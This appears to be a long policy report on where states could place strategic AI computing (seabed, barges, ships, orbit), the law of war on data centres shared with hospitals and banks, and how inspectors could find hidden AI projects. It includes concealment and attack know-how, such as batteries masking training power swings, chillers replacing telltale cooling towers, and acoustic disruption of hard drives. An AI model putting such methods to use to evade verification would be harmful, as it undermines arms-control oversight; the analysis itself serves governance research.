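The warmth of a running cluster would be hard to see from above. The rise in the water's temperature is roughly

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and d the depth of water through which the heat mixes. For 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3 °C. The sea surface varies by that much naturally, and Teague and colleagues expect most open coasts to have faster currents. In a lake or a sheltered inlet the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so an owner who wanted secrecy would have to avoid the calm water where building looks easiest.

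The cluster's electrical transformers would also hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and an underwater microphone might pick up the tone 5 to 20 km away. A coastal state's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a rival would usually have to plant the microphone inside them. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators hum at the same pitch, so the rival would need to send an underwater drone with sonar to be sure it had found the cluster. An alert owner could hear the drone coming.

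Satellites can't see a cluster under 30 metres of seawater, but they can see it being built. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. The pods would come from a small number of large shipyards, and repair ships would keep returning to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cluster would be easier to hide in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. But they warn inspectors that a cable laid before monitoring began, or as part of a commercial project, might attract no attention.

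If a rival did find the pods, the water would give them little protection from a navy. It would stop drones like the ones that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, but not divers, mines or torpedoes, and cutting the power cable would shut down every pod that depended on it. An attacker might also escape blame. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that explosives had wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, but the attack proved difficult to attribute. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little retaliation to fear, so a seabed site that is no longer secret may be a more tempting target than one on land.

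Attackers could also use sound against underwater data centers. Teague and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary underwater speakers, playing at about 5 kilohertz, disturbed hard drives enough to make servers drop out of a storage system within minutes. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) describes work on locating such speakers, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Owners can avoid the problem more simply by using solid-state drives, which have no moving parts.

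### On barges and ships

No large floating data centre is operating yet, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026). One of the projects furthest along is in Texas, where the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries would moor two 50 MW units at a riverbank and connect them to the local grid. Samsung signed an engineering contract with the developer, Mousterian, in July 2026, but PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas* reports that the construction order depends on Mousterian finding a tenant. Hanwha Ocean has shown a 60 MW design, and Japanese and Singaporean companies also have projects.

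A moored barge is about as exposed as a data centre on land. It has a fixed address and relies on a substation ashore, and an attack on one in Texas would be an attack on US territory, just as it would be on land. Its advantage is that it could be replaced sooner after an attack. Samsung says it could deliver a unit in as little as 12 months, about a year sooner than a comparable site on land, because the shipyard can fit out the halls while the port prepares the berth. An owner could also keep spare barges, or tow a surviving one to another port that has a berth with enough power and fibre.

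Clubic's *Samsung Heavy Industries dévoile un data center flottant révolutionnaire* reports that Samsung considered barges that would generate all their own electricity but chose shore power. A ship at sea can't draw power from shore. If its generators turned half the energy in their fuel into electricity, a 50 MW data ship would burn about 170 tonnes of liquefied natural gas a day. Twenty such ships, enough for 1 GW, would burn a large gas tanker's cargo in about three weeks. Panthalassa, an American start-up, is developing floating computers that run on wave power, with no grid connection.

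A moving ship is harder to hit than a building. At 20 knots it travels about 18 km in the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. But a rival's submarine can follow it, and many anti-ship missiles can home in on a moving target. Ships are also difficult to hide. Large ships have to broadcast their identity and position, and radar satellites can spot one that switches off its transponder. Regular visits from a gas tanker would make a ship carrying a data centre even easier to identify.

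A ship has some legal protection, but less than a site on home soil. On the high seas, only the country whose flag a merchant ship flies normally has authority over it, and a government ship on non-commercial service has full immunity. NATO's guarantee covers members' vessels in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, but not in the Pacific. States have also carried out attacks at sea that did not lead to war, though similar attacks on land probably would have. In 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with much of its code equipment aboard, and the United States did not retaliate by force. A rival that seized a ship carrying an AI model could take the weights as well as the chips.

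### The state of computing in orbit

At the end of 2026, orbital AI computing is limited to a few small experiments, though some very large projects are planned. Starcloud, an American start-up, ran an advanced GPU on a satellite in late 2025. Google launched the prototype for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It carries four of Google's AI chips, but its power supply of about a kilowatt can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to test laser links between two satellites in 2027.

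On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, at altitudes of about 500 to 1,000 km. The first must be operating by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. But SpaceX warned in its stock-market filing that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

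Other companies have filed for smaller constellations, including 88,000 satellites for Starcloud and 51,600 for Blue Origin, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). China's Adaspace launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Their announced combined computing power is about that of a few H100s.

### Heat, launch and links

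A satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

2 × ε × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates (about 0.87 for a good coating). At 300 K, or 27 °C, that is roughly 800 watts, so 1 GW needs about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Sunlight and warmth from the Earth would add to that. Hotter panels can be smaller. At 370 K, the temperature at which Musk says GPUs can run, the area falls to a little over half a square kilometre. The solar panels would be larger than either, at about 2.5 square kilometres if they yield 400 watts per square metre.

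An owner would have to divide a 1 GW data centre among many satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) treats a 100 kW satellite as roughly equal to one rack on the ground, so 1 GW would take about 10,000 satellites. SpaceX's planned Starlink V3 satellite has about 100 kW of solar power and weighs 2 tonnes, so 10,000 of them would weigh 20,000 tonnes. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts today's launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram. At those prices, the launches would cost $30–58 billion, at least as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE. At the $200 a kilogram that Google hopes for by around 2035, they would cost $4 billion.

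Nobody could routinely repair the satellites. They last about five years, so the owner would have to launch some 2,000 replacements a year to keep their number constant. Radiation can also flip bits in a chip's memory without triggering an alarm. Google's ground tests suggested that this hardly matters when running a model but is more of a problem in training, where errors can build up.

The links between satellites are the largest obstacle to training. Van Berkel models 8,000 satellites in a cube, each linked by laser to its six nearest neighbours at 100 Gbit/s. The two halves of this network can exchange about 2,900 times less traffic than those of a data centre on the ground. The satellites would train a trillion-weight model roughly 400 times more slowly, so a 100-day run would take more than a century. Google hopes for links a hundred times faster, which would reduce the slowdown to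 about four times.

Van Berkel assumes that the satellites average their adjustments at every step. Low-communication training would reduce the load on the links between them, though nobody has tried it with thousands of copies of a model. Running a finished model is much easier, because one satellite can answer a user's question by itself. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) likewise limits its proposal to running models and calls the links that training needs "currently impractical in orbit".

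### Attacking a constellation

An owner can't hide a satellite. The United States publishes the orbits of most objects it tracks, and amateur astronomers follow many of the secret ones. A computing satellite also glows in the infrared, because nearly all the power it uses becomes heat, which it must radiate away.

Its protection comes from having many satellites. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, but no country is known to have thousands of such weapons. The American test in 2008 used an SM-3 interceptor, a type that now costs more than $10 million. At the chip prices used earlier, a satellite with one rack would carry about $2.5 million worth of chips and cost a few million more to build and launch. If launch costs fall as Google hopes, the attacker would run out of money first.

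Only satellites that work alone and far apart have this advantage. Satellites used for training need to fly close together, because laser links carry much more data over short distances. Google's design in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre. At orbital speed, fragments from one broken satellite could cripple many of its neighbours. A design with fewer, bigger satellites has a similar weakness. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16 MW satellite, and a gigawatt would need only about 63 of these.

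Debris would also harm the attacker. Near 500 km, thin air usually drags fragments down within years, but at 1,000 km they can stay up for centuries. A country with its own valuable satellites has reason to hold back, though one losing a war may attack anyway. A nuclear explosion in space would do much wider damage. An American test in 1962, Starfish Prime, crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

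An attacker could also cut the satellites off without damaging them. Laser beams between satellites are too narrow to jam easily, but SpaceX's backup control link uses radio, and the data still has to reach users on the ground. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network without attacking a satellite. An attacker could stop the supply of replacement satellites by destroying the launch sites, which are few and easy to hit. Hacking, jamming and even shooting down satellites need not kill anyone, so threats of heavy retaliation are less believable than they would be for an attack on a campus in Indiana.

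### What each could run, and when

The dates below are rough estimates from builders' schedules and the obstacles already described.

| Site | Operating in late 2026 | Running finished models | Training near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | At most 24 MW at one site | Now, at small scale | Around 2030, for a state that accepts heavy losses |
| Moored barges | Nothing large | From about 2028 | Around 2030, with many barges side by side |
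| Ships under way | Nothing large | Around 2030 | Only with low-communication training, which nobody has tested at sea |
| Orbit | Single chips | Small scale from 2028, large in the 2030s | Mid-2030s at the earliest |

Barges are the most likely of the four to host frontier training, because technicians can walk aboard and network cables can run along the quay. They are also the least protected, so their main use in a conflict would be to replace lost capacity quickly. The seabed can offer secrecy to a state willing to pay for it, but with perhaps an eighth of the computing power of the largest single site in May 2026. Van Berkel considers even ten years optimistic for cost-effective frontier training in orbit. A widely scattered constellation could keep a finished model running after the loss of many satellites, which would help a government whose data centres on the ground had stopped working.

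Backup copies need none of this construction, because any ship or satellite could carry a drive that holds one. A missile submarine, which navies already design to survive a nuclear war, could carry an encrypted copy at almost no extra cost.

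## Mixing strategic AI work with civilian computing

Building at sea or in orbit takes years, but an owner can mix strategic work with civilian computing much sooner because most large AI sites can already do both. A rival might then fail to recognise the project among a company's ordinary work, or might recognise it but hold back because an attack would also harm hospitals, banks and other customers.

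### Telling strategic work from commercial work

A company can use the same AI chip to answer a student's question in the morning, train a model in the afternoon and search satellite images for tanks in the evening. It only has to load different software and weights. Armed forces already share commercial machines. Amazon hosts the American military's Maven Smart System, and Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on the public cloud, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in October combined everyday cloud services with AI computing.

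A strategic project may not need its own model. A model that a company sells to programmers might also do AI research or help plan a military campaign. A rival would then have to find out how the owner was using the model, which is harder than finding out whether the owner was training one.

Outsiders can look for several signs, but each has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | What it may suggest | Why it can mislead |
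|---|---|---|
| Power use | Sharp, regular swings suggest training | Batteries can smooth the swings |
| Network design | Very fast links among thousands of chips suit training | Companies install them so that they can switch chips between jobs |
| Purchases | A company has more chips than its customers could use | Companies buy ahead of demand |
| Staffing | Researchers gain security clearances or stop publishing | Companies also keep secrets from competitors |

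Power use reveals the most about the type of work. In ordinary training, the chips all pause together to exchange data, so the site's demand for electricity jumps up and down. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. When a site serves customers, its demand follows their waking hours instead. But batteries could hide the swings from training. If a site's demand swung by 60 MW every few seconds, batteries that supply 60 MW for five seconds would need to hold only 83 kilowatt-hours, about as much as one large electric car, although delivering the energy that fast would take hundreds of car batteries. Owners also have an innocent reason to install batteries, because the swings strain the grid.

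Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a hostile state's work from its power use. Inspectors might manage it if they could briefly read the code, because they could then record the power use of known jobs on the same machines. Even then, they would learn only the type of work, not its purpose, because training a better chatbot takes the same chips and network, and much the same power, as training a better military planner.

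Rivals can sometimes detect a strategic project from the behavior of its staff. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be a much weaker clue to an AI project today, because AI companies already publish little about their best methods.

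Inspectors with access to a site could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner records every job, and inspectors check the record, partly by rerunning some of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. They then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for forbidden work. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the inspectors can account for 95% of their time. The other 5% equals 5,000 chips working full time. By the earlier estimates, that is far too few to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in any useful time, but enough to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. Inspectors using compute accounting could therefore rule out a large secret training run at a commercial site but still miss AI systems doing research there in secret.

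### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme behind civilian work for about 15 years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and the next year its leaders secretly ordered a new programme to develop them. Biopreparat, which ran much of the programme, officially belonged to a civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but generals directed it and the armed forces set its tasks. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff.

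The cover worked partly because much of it was true. Biopreparat also made vaccines and other ordinary products. Its anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan shared a complex with a pesticide and fertiliser factory. Many junior employees knew only their own tasks, and managers told some of them that the secret work was defensive.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was not part of Biopreparat, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Western intelligence agencies suspected a weapons programme but did not understand Biopreparat's role until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Despite obstruction by their hosts, they saw test chambers that made little sense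 for civilian research, and an employee mentioned work on smallpox. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

An AI project could hide behind civilian work as Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, did, since AI chips, like fermenters, have both civilian and military uses. A senior insider could reveal the purpose of Biopreparat's buildings, which satellite photographs could not. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. But the case also suggests that a closed state can keep tens of thousands of people quiet for a long time.

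An AI project needs far more equipment, however. The main anthrax line at Stepnogorsk used ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each, which fitted in one building. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 150–200 MW. Size alone would not give the project away, because companies openly build huge AI sites. Its share of the country's chips would be harder to hide. A secret project with 400,000 H100-equivalents would take nearly half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and Chinese companies would wonder where the chips had gone. The United States has many more chips, which would make a project of that size less conspicuous, but its companies answer to investors, auditors and journalists, and their researchers often change employers.

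Biopreparat was also illegal, so a defector could show that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty. No treaty bans training a powerful model. A defector from an AI project might reveal its progress and its owner's plans for the model, but a rival would still have to decide whether that justified an attack.

### The law on targets and shields

If a rival does identify the project, civilian use of the site may still discourage an attack, partly through the laws of war. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the treaties in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross). These are the rules that matter most for a data centre:

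- Article 52 lets attackers aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances. Everything else is civilian. If attackers are in doubt about an object that normally has a civilian use, they have to presume that it is civilian.
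- Article 51(5) bans an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Article 51(7) bans the use of civilians' presence or movements to shield a place from attack. Under Article 51(8), a defender who breaks this ban does not release the attacker from its own duties to civilians.
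- Article 58 requires the defender, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

The law has no middle category for shared sites. *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, explains that "dual-use" is not a formal legal concept. Just Security, an American law journal, notes that calling a data centre "critical" or "essential" also has no bearing on whether an attacker may legally hit it.

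By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists China as a party. Russia and Ukraine are also parties, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*. The basic rules on targets, proportionality and precautions also bind every state as customary law, so the United States and China would both have to follow them in a war with each other.

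These rules govern how states fight, while the UN Charter governs whether they may attack at all. A preventive strike on an AI project that had harmed nobody would be hard to justify as self-defence.

The ban on human shields in Article 51(7) concerns where people are, and a hospital's patients are not inside the data centre that stores their records. A company that rents servers to a hospital therefore does not obviously break the ban, even if it hopes to discourage an attack. Article 58 fits better because it also covers civilian objects, but it requires only feasible precautions.

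### A site that trains a model and serves hospitals

Suppose an American company trains a model in two halls of a ten-hall campus and has a contract to supply it to the armed forces for planning operations. The other eight halls serve customers, including hospitals and banks. The United States and China go to war, and China considers attacking the campus.

The two training halls would probably be military objectives because of their purpose, which in law means their intended future use. But that use has to be close to certain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the fullest legal analysis of the 2026 strikes, explains that a company's general business with the armed forces isn't enough, because the site itself must serve them. If the company were training its next commercial model, which officers might find useful, the halls would probably remain civilian. This is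 a problem for MAIM, because the project a rival fears most might be a company's effort to automate AI research, with no military customer yet.

Just Security adds that having trained a military model does not make a data centre a lawful target once the model is in use. If the finished model runs elsewhere and the data centre does no further military work, China loses its legal grounds for attacking it at about the time when an attack would be too late to deny its rival the model.

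China would also have to decide which buildings it could lawfully attack. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, which discusses Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer's warehouses, argues that a shared owner does not make separate buildings one target. By this reasoning, China could attack the two training halls but not the other eight. If the company spread the run over all ten halls, however, all ten could become targets. The same would apply to a run spread over ten civilian campuses, so distributed training can expose more civilian computing to lawful attack.

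Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh the loss of civilian servers in a building that also houses strategic AI work. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not, because the whole building becomes a military objective. Israel used this reasoning to defend its destruction of a media building in Gaza in 2021, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*. The ICRC holds that attackers must still weigh harm to the civilian parts. If a rival's attack on a US training run destroyed a hospital's servers in the same hall, the United States could not object to their loss without contradicting its own position.

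Under both views, the attacker must count the deaths and injuries it could foresee outside the building. If patients would die because a hospital lost its systems, those deaths count. People who only lose access to their bank accounts do not count, unless this leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Whether the loss of a service counts by itself is unsettled. States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

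The military advantage of an attack, which is weighed against civilian harm, shrinks if the project has copies elsewhere. Just Security argues that destroying one of several copies still gives a definite but small advantage, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack excessive. Backing up the model therefore strengthens the site's legal protection, but backing up civilian customers' systems, such as the hospital's, weakens it because an attack would endanger fewer people.

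### What lawyers wrote about the strikes of 2026

Most of the lawyers who wrote about Iran's strikes on Amazon doubted that the strikes were legal, mainly because nobody had shown that armed forces used the buildings. According to Lawfare, Iran claimed that the American military had hosted systems there for intelligence analysis and war simulations. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) called the strikes likely war crimes. The security researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian.

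Just Security reached no final verdict because too few facts were public. It noted that the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep its military data on American soil or on its own bases. Iranian state television had said that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. But the law requires an attacker to establish a target's military role before attacking.

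The lawyers differed more over what would follow if armed forces did use such a site. Moffet and Travers argue that a missile attack might still be indiscriminate, because a missile can't pick out the military servers. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant view the entire facility can become a target. He added that the decision to share the facility could raise legal concerns if sharing makes a strike more likely or more harmful to civilians. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, likewise accepts that commercial centres supporting military AI may sometimes be military objectives. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

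Ukraine may have had a better case for striking Yandex. The strikes aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, which relays a Politico report. A RUSI researcher still thought they probably broke the law. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, said storing military intelligence or running military AI could make a data centre a lawful target, but hosting propaganda bots could not, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

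Moffet and Travers want states to keep military and civilian data centres physically apart, just as states are not allowed to put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) leaves open whether the law already requires this. Just Security describes three ways to reduce the danger. A state can build its own military data centres, as South Korea has done. It can put military work in separate modules, like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If military and civilian work have to share machines, it can at least keep military work off machines that run health or banking systems.

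### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large AI data centres in remote places, and compare this to the superpowers' practice of putting missile silos far from big cities. A remote site puts fewer people near an attack, but an attack could still harm people far away who depend on the site. A data centre in the Texas desert, for example, can serve hospitals in Houston. To protect those people too, the owner would have to run essential civilian services elsewhere.

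Building a site far from its users matters little, because a chatbot user would not notice a few milliseconds of extra delay. Giving up civilian customers, however, can be expensive. At the Emirati price, a 1 GW site holds roughly $20 billion of chips. If the chips last five years, they cost $4 billion a year, and leaving them idle 40% of the time would waste $1.6 billion a year. A company that also uses the site for civilian work can sell those idle hours to customers.

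Armed forces have their own reasons to share computing sites with civilians. According to UNIDIR, only commercial cloud companies can now manage computing on the scale that modern operations demand. Just Security reports that Israel says it could not get the same capabilities from state-owned centres alone. Armed forces also want computers close to the fighting for urgent work, so they may use whatever commercial site is nearby.

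These reasons apply least to the strategic projects that rivals fear most. A lab racing to build superintelligence wants every chip it can get, all year round, so it would lose little by having a site to itself. It might still refuse to move to a remote site, because a rival could more easily order an attack that would kill fewer civilians. Supporters of MAIM favor remote sites partly for this reason, since they want the threat of attack to be believable.

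### Whether mixing prevents attacks or adds to the deaths

Civilian use did not protect the sites that Iran and Ukraine attacked in 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* that after the Iranian strikes, people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. Murphy suggests in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that Iran may have hit the sites simply because they were large, fragile and undefended. RUSI sees the strikes as a way to hurt America's Gulf allies and impose economic costs. If so, civilian dependence on the sites was one reason to attack them. But both attackers were already at war, and nobody can count any attacks that civilian use prevented.

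The earlier inequality, which weighs an attack's chance of success (p) and the loss it would prevent (L) against the cost of retaliation (R), helps to show when mixing might work. Mixing adds a cost C for harming civilians, which might include sanctions, lost allies and heavier retaliation:

p × L > R + C

If L is 100, p is 0.7 and R is 50, the expected benefit of attacking is 70, which exceeds R by 20, so C has to be greater than 20 to prevent the attack. If the attacker believes its survival is at stake, L is far larger and C would have to be larger too. If it wants to hurt civilians, C is negative. Mixing therefore protects a project best against a state that cares about its reputation and has only a moderate interest in stopping the project, and much less against the frightened great power that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

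If mixing fails to deter an attack, it can make the attack much deadlier. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a separate site would kill 50 people and an attack on a shared one would kill 500, mostly patients in hospitals that lose their computer systems. If mixing lowers the chance of attack from 20% to 15%, the expected number of deaths rises from 10 to 75. Mixing would save lives only if it lowered the chance below 2%. This calculation leaves out any wider war that the attack might start. Preventing such a war could justify mixing.

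Companies can have ordinary business reasons to run AI projects and civilian services at the same site, so sharing alone is weak evidence that an owner wants a civilian shield. A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence. A company has no obvious commercial reason to move hospital systems into its training halls during a crisis, or to stop hospitals from keeping copies elsewhere. A company that gives essential services their own halls and regularly tests their backups is probably not using them as a shield. But if a company simply keeps its existing customers during a crisis, observers couldn't tell from that whether it wants the revenue or the protection.

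Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that would help states spare sites that only run consumer services. They think an AI inspector might one day check a site's code and report only whether it complied. Inspections could settle some doubts about intent, but a rival could also use them to learn which data halls to attack. An owner who relied on civilian work for disguise would have good reason to refuse them.

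Without inspections, a state may assume that its rival's civilian work is like its own. Alibek, who had helped hide Biopreparat's weapons behind civilian science, assumed the United States was doing the same. By his account, he changed his mind only after touring American laboratories in December 1991.

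## Can a hidden AI project be found?

A state that suspects its rival of hiding an AI project can look for the building, the chips or the people. Large buildings are hard to hide. Even at a small site, the chips leave sales records and one informant can expose the project.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out how small a site can get before searchers can no longer find it. They divide enforcing an AI treaty into three jobs: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third job to fail first as dangerous work needs fewer chips, because it is the only one where inspectors don't know where to start. They leave out consumer graphics cards and consider only what is technically possible.

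### What a building shows from above

A state can photograph its rival's territory from orbit without permission. The most useful feature in the pictures is the cooling equipment, which varies with the size of the site. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's grades, at about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What looks similar | If the owner hides it |
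|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Other data centres, heavy industry | Difficult to conceal, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | Few buildings of that size | Searchers could well miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Searchers would probably miss it |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings | Nothing distinctive to find |

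A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could be given away by a cooling plant that is large for its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But builders choose towers for data centres of this size because they are economical, so an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost could install rows of air-cooled chillers instead.

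The 10 MW threshold depends on a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program could find sites of that size. Intelligence agencies may also do better with sharper images and more analysts.

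Searching a whole country is harder than recognising a data centre in one picture. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI also searches land-use maps and gas-turbine permits. Even in the United States, where many of these records are public, the group may miss sites under 100 MW. A secret project in China would not file public permits.

Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, from the side as well as from above. But they show only the outside of a building, and a state with good air defences can keep them away.

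An underground site hides its cooling plant better, but its builders have to dispose of the excavated rock. Based on the earlier estimate for a gigawatt site, digging the halls for a 100 MW site would produce about 40,000 cubic metres of rock. A large open-pit mine can move that much in a day, so a working mine would be good cover. Teague and colleagues expect an underground site to be easier to disguise during construction than one on the seabed, though it might be easier to detect once finished.

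### Heat, power and vibration

Thermal images can show whether a finished building is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres that show when a site starts up, often days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells these images, and its claim that it can monitor sites in any weather is doubtful because clouds block thermal infrared.

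A thermal survey can correct the mistaken impression that a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey. The building's cooling units were in place and its reported start date was October 2025, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running.

Observers cannot tell from heat alone whether a site is used for AI, since factories and power stations are warm too. An owner can also release the heat into water. A 100 MW site would warm a river flowing at 240 cubic metres a second by only 0.1 °C.

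Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws roughly the same power around the clock while most commercial buildings use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide at 10 MW. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also have steady demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, 137 of which American officials have identified. A 100 kW site would be lost among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. A foreign searcher would need the utility's cooperation or a source inside it to get the records, which do not cover sites that run on private generators.

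A hydroelectric dam would help its owner hide an AI project because it generates power on site, has plenty of cold water, and gives builders a reason to dig. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a scenario in which China hid a secret programme under such a dam and concluded that the programme would probably fail.

Searchers near a suspected underground site could listen for the vibration of its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because nobody can place sensors all over a rival's territory, and the owner could mount the machinery on dampers. Scher and Thiergart also caution that an underground survey that finds a cavern may not show whether it contains a data centre, a command post or a waterworks.

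### Counting the chips

Chip accounting does not depend on recognizing a building from its appearance. The searcher estimates how many chips factories have produced and subtracts those that can be traced to their owners. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, belong to known companies. They expect that searchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

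For most purposes this limit is too high. To reach it, one owner would have to collect every missing chip, and many of them probably belong to small companies that nobody has traced. But the limit could also be too low. The total is an estimate, and an error of 5% would add or remove a million chips. A known owner could also secretly lend chips to its government. Chips also differ in speed, so a million chips are not the same as a million H100-equivalents.

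Even if the limit is correct, a frontier project could fit within it, since a million H100-equivalents would be more than the largest single site had in May 2026. An American analyst worried about China would also have to consider the 1.12 million chips listed in the data under China with no company named, because a state project could use any of them.

Analysts may know who owns a chip but not where it is. The Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites. In 2025 Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, counted 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them in operation, but we can't tell from a list of known sites how many others exist.

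Scher and Thiergart propose one thorough count of chips, based on owners' declarations, visits and factory records, followed by tracking with cameras or location signals sent by the chips. Each chip would sign its signals with a secret digital key, so an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If the tracking of new chips worked, searchers would need to find hidden chips only once, at the start.

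The AI Futures Project gives the most explicit estimate of what such a count would miss. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group thinks investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the biggest sites are obvious and chip companies keep customer records (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

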